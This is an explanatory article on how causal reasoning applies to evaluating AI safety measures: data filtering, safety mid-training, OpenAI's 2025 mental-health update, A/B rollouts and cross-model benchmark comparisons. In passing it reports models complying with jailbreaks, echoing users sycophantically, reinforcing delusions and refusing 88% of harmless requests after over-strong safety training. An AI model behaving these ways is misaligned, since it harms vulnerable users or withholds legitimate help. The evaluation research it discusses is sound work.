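The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options weren't shown, but still scored 9 to 10 points above guessing when they were. Their general ability hardly changed. They also resisted retraining far longer than models with other safeguards when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge.

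The researchers released only one model for each filter setting, presumably because a single run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The error bars in their plots come from repeated attacks on the same models, so they don't show how much the results would vary by chance if someone trained the models again.

Some indirect evidence makes luck an unlikely explanation for the drop in hazardous knowledge. The researchers also trained two models with other combinations of the filters, making four filtered models in all. With the options hidden, those four scored between 24.4% and 26.8%, and the unfiltered model scored 36.3%. The 2.4-point spread among the four includes both luck and real differences between the filters, yet even the highest-scoring of them was 9.5 points below the unfiltered model.

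The smaller differences are harder to interpret. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain in general ability comes from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The model trained with the weak filter scored 54.1%, compared with 47.1% for the unfiltered model. The other model that used the classifier in the annealing stage scored 51.8%, while the two that used only the list of terms in that stage scored 47.3% and 48.9%. This suggests that the annealing data made a difference, but with only two models of each kind, the pattern could still be due to chance.

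### What "filtering" includes

The filter changed more than one thing about the training data. The researchers wanted every model to train on the same number of tokens, so they replaced most of the removed text by repeating some of the remaining text. For the weak filter, they also replaced the documents removed from the annealing stage with flagged documents that the classifier had then cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

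The strong filter must have removed a lot of ordinary biology along with the hazardous text. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably much lower on web pages. When the classifier removed only documents that it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, it took out 0.94% of the first-stage documents, instead of 8.42%.

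As a graph, the treatment looks like this:

filter → hazardous text removed → hazardous knowledge
filter → ordinary biology removed → hazardous knowledge
filter → repeated and replacement text → hazardous knowledge

Because the experimenters set the filter, the experiment identifies the effect of the whole package, but not the effect along any one of the three routes. Every model trained with the strong filter went through all three changes together, so the data lack overlap, with no model that lost the hazardous text but kept the ordinary biology.

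The replacement text may well matter. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on biology papers rewritten to contain false information, expecting this to suppress hazardous knowledge further. Instead, the models' scores on the hazardous questions often rose. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology helped the models find shortcuts in the test. If so, harmless scientific replacements could also raise the score a little, and the measured effect of the weak filter's package would then understate the effect of the removal.

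Extra training runs could separate the parts. Researchers could train a third model after removing a random 8.42% of the documents and repeating some of the rest. Comparing it with the strongly filtered model would show the effect of which documents were removed, because the amounts removed and repeated would be the same. They could train another model with only the ordinary biology removed. Even then, "the effect of removal alone" is not fully defined until one specifies whether training replaces the removed data or ends sooner.

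The experiment measures the effect of the whole procedure, which is enough for a developer who plans to copy all of it. But a developer who plans to use a more precise filter, or to leave out the replacements, needs to know what effect each part has.

### From hazardous knowledge to harmful outputs

A low score on WMDP-Bio doesn't in itself mean fewer harmful outputs. Knowledge is a mediator on the way to them:

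filter → hazardous knowledge → harmful outputs

The second arrow also depends on many other things, including whether the model refuses to answer and whether the user could supply the missing facts. The models in this experiment were not trained as chat assistants, so the researchers tested their knowledge and did not measure how they would respond to real requests. The filtered models did answer questions on hazardous biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore produce harmful outputs that it could not produce from its own knowledge.

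Filtering may not help at all with some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which other researchers filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the filtered models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not against tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can learn from almost any part of the data. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the results so far.

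*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures unsafe responses directly. The safety measure it tests is an extra stage of training between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. The researchers collected about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe, and had each base model write documents and worked reasoning about them, ending in an answer or a refusal. A judge model discarded the poor responses, and the base model then trained on the rest, about 200 million tokens. The outcome is the share of harmful requests the model complies with, according to a grader model, averaged over seven public test sets. The test prompts and the grader were the same for both models in each pair.

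| Model | Unsafe responses without the stage | Unsafe responses with it | General ability without it | General ability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 6.6% | 47.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 4.9% | 70.3% | 77.1% |

Two small Llama models showed similar drops, from 31.3% to 10.1% and from 41.4% to 5.9%. The paper gives single scores with no spread between seeds, but having five pairs partly makes up for this. If the extra stage did nothing, each pair would be equally likely to go up or down, and all five would go down only one time in 32. The size of the drops makes chance an even less plausible explanation.

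The models in these pairs had different amounts of training, though. Those in the "without" columns are base models that had none of the extra 200 million tokens. The rise in general ability shows that the models learned more than safety from this stage. Perhaps any training on questions and answers would have reduced the unsafe responses too.

Another experiment in the paper addresses this objection. Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen3-4B on the same amount of data and varied only the share of unsafe prompts. The version trained with no unsafe prompts gave unsafe responses to 46.6% of harmful requests, compared with 8.5% for the version trained on the usual mix, in which about a quarter of the prompts were unsafe. Those figures are averages over three test sets, one of which comes from the same collection as some of the training prompts. Without that test set, the averages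 are 29.4% and 2.8%, and the base model with no extra training averages 25.4%. So the extra training did not improve safety without unsafe prompts, and the unsafe prompts account for the drop.

In the same experiment, when every prompt in the mix was unsafe, the model complied with none of the harmful requests. But it also refused 88% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive refusal, compared with 9.7% for the usual mix. Comparing only harmful outputs would have made this version look the best.

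Later training needs the same check, because users get models that have been through fine-tuning. In the paper's main comparison each model wrote its own fine-tuning examples, so the two models in a pair learned from different data. That difference is itself a result of the measure:

extra stage → fine-tuning examples → unsafe responses

The comparison therefore gives the effect of the stage together with its influence on the later data. In a separate set of runs, both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same examples, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over three mixes of safety and general examples, the rate of unsafe responses was 20.8% without the stage and 11.9% with it for the smallest Qwen model, 26.2% and 9.4% for the middle one, and 12.6% and 6.7% for the largest. The measure still reduces unsafe responses, but by 6 to 17 points, compared with 20 to 28 points before fine-tuning.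 The models in these pairs still differ by the 200 million extra tokens, and the runs with equal quantities of data stop before fine-tuning. A pair matched on both data quantity and fine-tuning examples would give the cleanest answer for a finished model.

### From small models to large ones

All of these models have at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest developers want to know about much bigger ones. König and colleagues call the small model a proxy. If ψ′ is the small recipe and ψ the large one, carrying the result over requires

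τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

The small experiment cannot confirm this equation. A controlled pair removes confounding only at the model size tested, and more seeds make the estimate more precise only for that size. In the backdoor formula, model size is a variable with no data at the level that matters. Finding out whether the effect carries over requires running the experiment on a larger model.

A weaker assumption is that the effect changes regularly with size, so that one can measure it at several sizes and extend the trend. This has worked well for some outcomes. König and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. But most such successes concern pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and improves smoothly as models grow. Predictions of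 benchmark scores have been mixed. Several studies also found that a trend held only while the mix of training data stayed the same, which is a problem for testing a data filter because the filter changes that mix.

*Safety Mid-Training* shows that a measure's effect on safety can vary irregularly with model size. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, the extra stage reduced unsafe responses from 66.3% to 18.0% in the smallest Qwen model and from 61.0% to 4.3% in the largest, but raised them from 6.0% to 12.3% in the middle one. These figures are for models fine-tuned on their own examples, half of them about safety, which may explain the increase. A team that had tested only the middle size on these prompts would have concluded that the measure does harm.

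The small pairs also don't show whether the reduction in percentage points, the percentage reduction, or neither stays constant in larger models. In Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning, the stage cut the rate of unsafe responses by 20.5 percentage points, or 81%. If a large model started at a hypothetical rate of 3%, an 81% reduction would bring it to about 0.6%, but a 20.5-point reduction would be impossible.

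Some harms don't occur in small models. If a model can't plan a long cyberattack, its rate of harmful outputs of that kind is zero with or without the measure, and the pair will show no effect however many seeds the team uses. König and colleagues note more generally that one can't study an emergent behaviour, one that appears only above a certain size, with models below that size. Small models can also make a measure look more effective than it would be in a large one. A small model that has never read about a pathogen may be unable to answer questions about it, while a large one might work out the answer from the related biology that the filter left in. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of how the effect changes with scale to future work.

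To save money without changing the size of the model, a team might fine-tune a finished large model on hazardous text as a stand-in for including that text in the pretraining data. This replaces one causal question with another. König and colleagues describe the same substitution in privacy research, where experimenters fine-tune a model several times on the same private data to estimate what it would leak if that data had appeared once in pretraining. Models tend to forget text that appeared only once, early in training, so the fine-tuning experiments overestimate the leak.

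For a measure that comes late in training, a developer can often avoid the extrapolation. It can save the large model just before the safety stage, make two copies, and continue one with the stage and the other with an equal amount of ordinary training. This takes little compute compared with pretraining. The extra stage for Qwen3-4B took nine hours on four GPUs. The developer can therefore also run several seeds, although these capture only the random variation that arises after the copy, and the result applies only to that one pretrained model. Testing a filter on pretraining data takes much more compute, because the two models must be trained separately from the start.

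## What can a comparison before and after an update show?

A developer has to plan a controlled pair of training runs in advance. Many public claims about safety measures rest on a simpler comparison of a product's behaviour before and after the developer updates it. In this comparison, the date determines which version of the model people use, and many other things change with the date.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, to respond better to people in mental distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that this work had reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. An undesired response is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines for such conversations, so the term covers more than plainly harmful replies.

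### Three kinds of evidence

OpenAI reports results for three topics: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each topic, it estimated how responses changed in production traffic (real conversations), asked clinicians to rate responses to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the automated test scores in more detail.

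| Topic | Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | Acceptable responses, automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27.3% → 92.6% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50.7% → 97.6% |

The traffic estimates and the automated tests compare the October model with the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August. The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, so the 39–52% improvement they found reflects both the October update and any differences between GPT-4o and the August GPT-5. OpenAI gives no clinicians' figure for the August model, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the update.

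The automated tests show the largest improvement. On the mental health test, the share of unacceptable responses fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%, compared with a 65% reduction in production traffic. There is no reason to expect the two reductions to match, because the tests, like OpenAI's later benchmark for Astra, consist of unusually hard cases.

### What else changed with the date?

The traffic estimate is the closest of the three to what most people want to know, since it concerns real users. To draw its graph, take each message and the reply to it as one case:

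date → new model → undesired response
date → routing → undesired response
date → other product changes → undesired response
date → who writes what → undesired response

Each of the last three lines creates a backdoor path between the new model and the outcome, such as:

new model ← date → who writes what → undesired response

Routing is the automatic choice of which model answers a message. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company had been sending messages with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer. From 3 October, it sent many of these messages to the updated GPT-5 Instant instead, so the new model and the new routing arrived on the same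 day.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list several other changes around that time. OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September, with extra content protections for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. It brought ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, to 16 more countries on 8 October and another 71 on 14 October. On 22 October it switched signed-out users to GPT-5 Instant.

The number of users was also growing. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive for a figure of 800 million a week that autumn, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts it above 900 million by February. OpenAI estimates that only about 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new users mostly want help with homework, undesired responses per million messages will fall even if nobody in distress gets a better reply. Measuring the rate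 only within sensitive conversations avoids this problem, but that rate can still fall if the conversations become milder. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified problematic exchanges.

Whether some of these changes are confounders depends on how we define X, the safety measure. OpenAI presents the retraining, the routing, wider access to crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks as parts of one effort. If X is that whole effort, the estimate should include the effect of the routing, but if X is the retraining alone, the routing is a confounder. OpenAI's wording varies. It credits the improvement on psychosis and mania to the update to GPT-5, but the improvement on self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The new subscriptions, the switch for signed-out users and seasonal changes in what people write are confounders under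 either definition. So are the parental controls, unless the claim is about everything OpenAI did for safety that autumn.

What users write can also change because of the new model. Someone who gets a less affirming reply to a delusion may stop writing about it, or may leave. This adds a path on which user behaviour is a mediator:

new model → who writes what → undesired response

Holding the mix of conversations fixed would therefore remove part of the update's effect along with the confounding.

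In the graph, the date lies on every backdoor path, so adjusting for it would block them all. But if everyone switches on the same day, each date has users of only one version, so there is no overlap.

### Daily figures around the launch

Without overlap, an analyst can still look at how the rate changed from day to day. An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a change to estimate whether the outcome jumped when the change happened. A simple version is

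Yₜ = a + bt + cSₜ + error

where t counts the days, Sₜ is 0 before the launch and 1 from the launch onwards, and b is the trend that was already under way. The estimated effect is the jump c.

The method can expose a trend that someone making a simple comparison would mistake for an effect of the update. Suppose, with invented numbers, that undesired responses start at 10 per 100,000 messages in mid-August and fall steadily by 0.4 each week, reaching 6 after ten weeks. The rate is 40% lower in the last week than in the first, but it doesn't jump at the launch, so c is zero.

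This approach replaces adjustment for the date with the assumption that, without the update, the earlier trend would have continued and nothing else would have caused a jump on the same day. With daily figures, we could separate the effect of the October update from the effects of the subscription launches on 8 and 14 October, which would show up as later jumps. We still couldn't separate it from the effect of the new routing, which started on the same day, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of the parental controls, which started four days earlier. OpenAI published only the total fall in each area.

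Rates of bad behaviour vary even when the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking models from August 2025 to March 2026. The median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during these periods, so users did not cause all of the variation.

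The drops reported in October 2025 are large by comparison. A 65% drop divides the rate by 2.9, and an 80% drop divides it by 5. Williams and colleagues list 27 changes in how often models produced disallowed content, across nine categories and three switches from one model to another. No rate fell by more than a factor of 2.5, although four rose by more than a factor of 3. Other topics and models may behave differently, but ordinary fluctuation seems unlikely to have caused the whole improvement in all three areas.

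### Replaying the same conversations

A developer can remove the effect of changes in users and their messages by giving both models the same conversations. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of real conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the reply for each kind of misbehaviour.

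In the graph, this removes the arrow from the date to who writes what. It also shows how strong that effect can be. The researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment and from the earlier deployment of GPT-5.2, using the same software both times. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the rates on the two sets of messages differed by a factor of about 2.5 at most. A shift that large towards less misbehaviour would make a true reduction of 12.5% look like one of 65%. This is the worst of 20 cases, so the typical distortion should be much smaller.

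Replays can also be wrong. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.2 gave 12.6 undesired responses per 100,000 in production. The replay forecast 10.6 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate after release was 32.1. Either users' conversations had changed or the replay didn't reproduce the live product closely enough. The researchers found that differences between the replay and the live product caused most of their largest errors.

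The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model. If the old model has spent an hour encouraging a delusion, the replay shows how the new model would reply at that point, but not whether a conversation with the new model would have reached it. The method works only for behaviours that are reasonably common. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit for these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

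For the October update, OpenAI could have replayed a random sample of August conversations through both models. That would have estimated the effect of the retraining on the August mix of conversations, excluding the effects of the routing and the new users.

### Tests built from old failures

The automated tests also give both models the same prompts, but OpenAI built its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had handled badly. Choosing prompts this way can make a new model look safer than the old one when it isn't.

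Suppose that two models are equally safe. Each fails 30% of a large set of prompts, and the failures are independent, so a prompt that one model fails is no harder than average for the other. A team builds a test from the prompts that the first model failed. On this test the first model fails 100% of the time and the second fails 30%. The second model seems to have cut failures by 70 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

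The selection works like this:

difficulty of the prompt → old model fails → prompt enters the test
old model's own weaknesses → old model fails
difficulty of the prompt → new model fails

The test includes prompts that are hard for every model, as the team intended. It also includes prompts that happen to exploit weaknesses specific to the old model, but no step adds prompts that exploit weaknesses specific to the new one.

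After creating the new tests, OpenAI ran the August model on them instead of counting its original failures. How much this helps depends on why the model originally failed. If every prompt in the example has a 30% chance of producing a failure on each attempt, the first model failed on the chosen prompts by chance, and a rerun brings its failure rate back to about 30%. If the first model instead always fails on the same 30% of prompts, the rerun gives 100% again, and the false gap of 70 points remains. A rerun therefore corrects for chance in the sampled responses, but not for choosing prompts that target one model's lasting weaknesses.

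Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that this second problem occurs with real models. They used each of 18 models in turn to filter out the easy questions from four tests of language understanding, then ranked all 18 models on the remaining questions. A model nearly always dropped several places when the filter had used the same pretrained model, and it never rose. They had fine-tuned the tested models separately from the filtering models, so the disadvantage carried over to a separately fine-tuned copy of the same pretrained model.

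Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that, in the extreme case, a test made up only of a model's failures should give that model a score of zero, however capable it is. Bowman adds that sufficiently similar models should also do very badly. This limits the possible bias in OpenAI's tests, because the October model is an update of the August one and probably shares many of its weaknesses, whereas the models in the invented example share none.

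A third model's score suggests that the mental health test covers more than the August model's peculiarities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) gave GPT-5 Thinking a score of 0.466 on this test, compared with 0.251 for the August version of GPT-5 Instant and 0.944 for the October version. The test was hard for both older models. However, OpenAI doesn't identify the "existing models" whose failures it used to build the test, and GPT-5 Thinking may have been one of them.

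Tests of this kind have also predicted poorly what happens after release. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Tests based on past failures predicted the direction correctly in 7 cases, while replays of ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12. Three of the tests' six misses were ties, because neither model failed any of the prompts about extremism. In the other three, the tests predicted the wrong direction. For example, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the test's failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in production rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 responses.

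A fairer test would use every prompt that at least one of the models fails. In the invented example, that is 51% of the prompts. Each model fails on 30/51, or 59%, of them, so the comparison correctly shows no difference. To build this test, the team has to run the new model on the whole pool before selecting any prompts. A random sample of traffic also avoids the problem, though it contains few difficult cases.

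### Difference-in-differences

Even with a fair test, some of the rise from August to October could come from general improvements in the model that had nothing to do with mental distress. Topics that the update did not target give an idea of how large these improvements were. A difference-in-differences estimate takes the change in the group that got the measure and subtracts the change in a group that did not:

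E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 1) − E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = 0)

Here Y₀ is the score before the update, Y₁ is the score after it, and X = 1 for the topics the update targeted. The two groups can start at different levels, because any fixed difference between them cancels out.

They do need parallel trends. Write Y₁(0) for the score that a topic would have had in October without the targeted training, and Y₀(0) for its score in August without it. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives a definition equivalent to

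E(Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | X = 1) = E(Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | X = 0)

The assumption is that, without the measure, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. If that holds, and the measure had no effect before it began and did not affect the comparison group, the estimate equals the average effect on the targeted topics. As *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) notes, the assumption is untestable, because nobody can observe how the targeted topics would have scored in October without the training.

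OpenAI's October tables allow a rough calculation. Scores rose by 0.65 on the new mental health test and by 0.47 on the new emotional reliance test. Excluding self-harm, the other nine categories, such as hate, extremism and personal data, rose by 0.05 on average. Scores on the two new tests therefore rose by about 0.60 and 0.42 more than that average.

The way OpenAI built the tests makes parallel trends doubtful here. All the tests were built from failures, but those in the nine comparison categories already existed when the August model came out. The two new tests came later, and the failures behind them may have come from the August model itself. If so, it scored low on those tests partly because they were built from its own failures, and a different model would have scored higher even without any training on distress. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich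 (2022) analyse how the choice of who gets treated determines whether trends can be parallel. In one of their examples, if people enrol in job training after an unusually bad year, their earnings would probably have recovered somewhat without the course.

Self-harm is a useful check because the update targeted it and OpenAI measured it with two older tests. Those scores rose by 0.059 and 0.085, only 0.009 and 0.035 more than the average of the nine comparison categories. Perhaps the August model already handled self-harm fairly well, leaving less to gain. But the gains on the new tests, 0.60 and 0.42, could also be larger because the selection of cases exaggerated them.

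The result also depends on the scale. The nine comparison categories started at an average of 0.80, so they could not have risen by more than 0.20. Their failures fell from 0.196 to 0.146, a drop of about 26%. If failures on the new tests would also have fallen by 26% without the targeted training, the estimated effects shrink to 0.47 for mental health and 0.34 for emotional reliance. The self-harm results look better on this scale, because failures there fell by 44% and 47%. Trends that are parallel in percentage points are generally not parallel in percentages, which is why *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends that researchers justify their choice of scale.

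In November, OpenAI published new scores for the same two models, and the estimate for emotional reliance fell by half:

| Scores published | Average rise in nine other categories | Mental health: rise, and difference from the nine | Emotional reliance: rise, and difference from the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.05 | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.47, 0.42 |
| November 2025 | 0.09 | 0.69, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.21 |

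Because the models had not changed, the difference must come from the measurement. Willison complained that OpenAI gives almost no detail about what these benchmarks test, so outsiders cannot tell what happened. The estimate for mental health held steady, but it still depends on how OpenAI selected the cases.

The training may also have affected the comparison group. A model trained to detect distress might also answer a threatening message more carefully. Some of the 0.05 rise would then be an effect of the update, and subtracting the full 0.05 would make the estimates too low.

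Researchers could at least check whether scores on the targeted and untargeted topics had moved in parallel before October if they had results from several earlier versions. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* recommends plotting such earlier data, reporting whether the check could have detected a serious violation, and showing how well the conclusion holds up if the trends differ somewhat. OpenAI's October tables contain only one score before the update and one after, so researchers can't do any of this with them.

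### Randomising the rollout

A developer that controls the rollout can avoid most of these assumptions. It can assign each account to the old or the new model at random and compare the two groups over the same days:

random assignment → model → undesired response
date → undesired response

The date no longer affects which model a user gets, so there is no backdoor path. Holidays, new subscriptions and other product changes reach both groups alike. For any day t, the effect is

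E(Y | X = 1, T = t) − E(Y | X = 0, T = t)

and both terms come from real users. This is the overlap that the October comparison lacked.

Companies often release updates gradually anyway, which can serve the same purpose. On each day of the rollout, the users who are still waiting show what would have happened without the update. If the order is random, this works like an experiment, and nobody waits longer than in an ordinary gradual release. Otherwise, the comparison again needs parallel trends. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 to paying users first, and they may well write about different things from other users.

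OpenAI could have separated the effects of the retraining and the routing by randomising them independently, giving four groups: both changes, retraining only, routing only, and neither. Comparing the groups would show what each change contributes and whether the two work better together.

Some safety measures are easier to test this way than others. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described short notes about earlier warning signs that the system passes to the model in rare, high-risk situations. These notes can be switched on or off for the same model. OpenAI compared responses to everyday chats with and without them, and users had no meaningful preference.

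Randomisation protects a comparison only if the analyst keeps everyone who was assigned. Looking only at sensitive conversations can bias the comparison, because the model can affect whether a conversation becomes or stays sensitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users of the old model exchange 100 sensitive messages and get 20 undesired responses, while 1,000 users of the new model exchange 40 sensitive messages and get 10. The rate per sensitive message rises from 20% to 25%, perhaps because the new model calmed the easier conversations early and left the difficult ones. The correct measure is undesired responses per assigned user, which fell by half.

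The main practical difficulty is that these events are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the old model gives 5 undesired responses per 100,000 messages and the new one gives 2. With 100,000 messages in each group, we would expect 5 events against 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each group, we would expect 50 against 20, a difference of about 3.6 standard deviations. Detecting a fall of only 10% with similar confidence would take more than 30 million messages per group. The true requirement is higher, because several messages often come from the same troubled user. These numbers are manageable for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but not for a small trial.

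OpenAI ran trials of this kind, known as A/B tests, before releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025. It warned that the error bars were wide because the trials were small and undesired responses were rare. The A/B results did not always agree with the tests built from old failures. On the mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.883, below the October model's 0.944, but in live use it seemed slightly better, with low statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score on emotional reliance fell from 0.812 to 0.785, while the live measurements showed an improvement with high confidence.

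## Can models that already exist be compared instead?

Only a developer can train extra versions of its own model or randomise a rollout. Everyone else has to compare models that already exist. Each developer chose which of its models would get the safety measure, and users chose which model to use, so these comparisons are not experiments.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 existing models as the planner of a simulated hospital robot. Each model got 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, and another model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. The median violation rate was 23.7% for the proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 72.8% for the open-weight models, which anyone can download. Better safety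 training at those three companies could explain the 49-point gap, but so could other differences between the groups. The open-weight group includes models as small as 0.6 billion parameters, and the two groups also differ in training data, fine-tuning and much else.

### Common causes across developers

Take each published model as one case. A graph for comparisons across developers needs at least these arrows:

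developer → safety training, compute, data mix
release date → safety training, compute, data mix
compute → safety training, harmful outputs
data mix → safety training, harmful outputs
safety training → harmful outputs

A rich company can afford both more compute and more safety work. Newer models tend to have more of both, whoever makes them. Two of the resulting backdoor paths are:

safety training ← developer → data mix → harmful outputs
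safety training ← release date → compute → harmful outputs

In this graph, compute and data mix together satisfy the backdoor criterion, because every backdoor path reaches the outcome through one of them. This holds only if neither developer nor release date has an arrow directly to harmful outputs. Neither omission is very believable, because developers also differ in how they fine-tune for ordinary helpfulness, and methods for that improve from year to year. With those arrows added, the analyst has to adjust for developer and release date as well.

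Nakao and Takemoto fitted a regression with model family, size and release date, which covers part of this list. Among the open-weight models, size and date were the main predictors of the violation rate. The regression is less useful for explaining the gap between proprietary and open-weight models, because only Google has models in both groups, the proprietary Gemini and the open-weight Gemma. Each of the other companies has only one type of model, so the effect of the type is hard to separate from the effect of the company.

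With few models, even a clear ranking is hard to interpret. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) compares five open-weight models on harmful requests. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, complied least often, and the smallest, with 12 billion, complied most often. The paper doesn't attribute the difference to size, because the models also differ in their training data and in how their developers trained them on human feedback. Comparing one company's models over time has the same problem. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) traces OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and lists as a limitation that gains in capability can't be separated from changes in training over the same years. Outsiders can't retrain a company's model with one part of the training left out to measure that part's effect.

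### Missing records and pooled families

König and colleagues treat comparisons of existing models as observational studies in which each training run is one observation. Their first concern is missing data. Companies routinely keep even the number of parameters of proprietary models secret, and developers of open-weight models commonly leave out the data mix, so analysts can't adjust for these variables. The safety measure can be just as hard to compare, because readers can't tell from a phrase such as "extensive safety training" which models got more of it.

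Researchers sometimes use stand-ins for missing variables. For example, they may use how well a model predicts text from some domain in place of that domain's share of the model's training data. A stand-in closes the backdoor path only to the extent that it tracks the real variable.

Another difficulty is that few training runs are fully documented, while a data mix alone can have thousands of components. Researchers therefore drop most of the variables and assume a simple relationship between the rest. This can work well for one simple treatment, such as model size, if the assumption is right, but it doesn't remove confounding by the dropped variables.

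König and colleagues name calendar time as a prominent confounder. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, it was partly a proxy for training on the tests' tasks. In a safety comparison, release date could similarly be a proxy for better safety training, cleaner data or greater familiarity with published safety tests. The comparison requires exchangeability, meaning that the models that got the measure must not differ systematically from the others in how they would have behaved with or without it. Researchers can't test this with observational data. König and colleagues find that much of the research they reviewed ignores the question.

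Comparing existing models also requires no interference, meaning that one model's treatment doesn't affect another model's outcome. Suppose a developer trains a new model partly on answers written by a competitor's safety-trained model. The new model may learn to refuse harmful requests even though its developer gave it no safety training. An analyst who recorded it as untreated would then underestimate the effect of safety training.

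Even without confounding, a study that pools many families estimates an average. With τ(ψ) again for the effect in recipe ψ, and Π for the collection of recipes in the sample, the result is an average over Π. The pooled study gives

τ̄ = E[τ(ψ)], averaged over the recipes ψ in Π

A developer wants to know τ for its own recipe, which can be far from the average across models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety measure lowers the harmful-output rate by 6 points in models with a lot of toxic text in their training data and by 1 point in the others. A sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 3.5 points, which is wrong for every model in it. Pooling model families makes the estimate more precise but less relevant to any particular model. Estimating the effect separately for each family would avoid this problem, but it needs many models per family.

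### Do safety scores track capability?

Since compute and data mix are often secret, many studies use a model's general capability instead. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models and 27 base models (models after pretraining only) on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They standardised these scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. The value of this combination for each model was its capability score. For chat models, the capability score captured 71% of the variation across the tests.

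They then computed the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, oriented so that a higher score is safer. A value of 1 means that the more capable model is always the safer one, and −1 means that it is always the less safe one. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models where they could estimate it. Some of the results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
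|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
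| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

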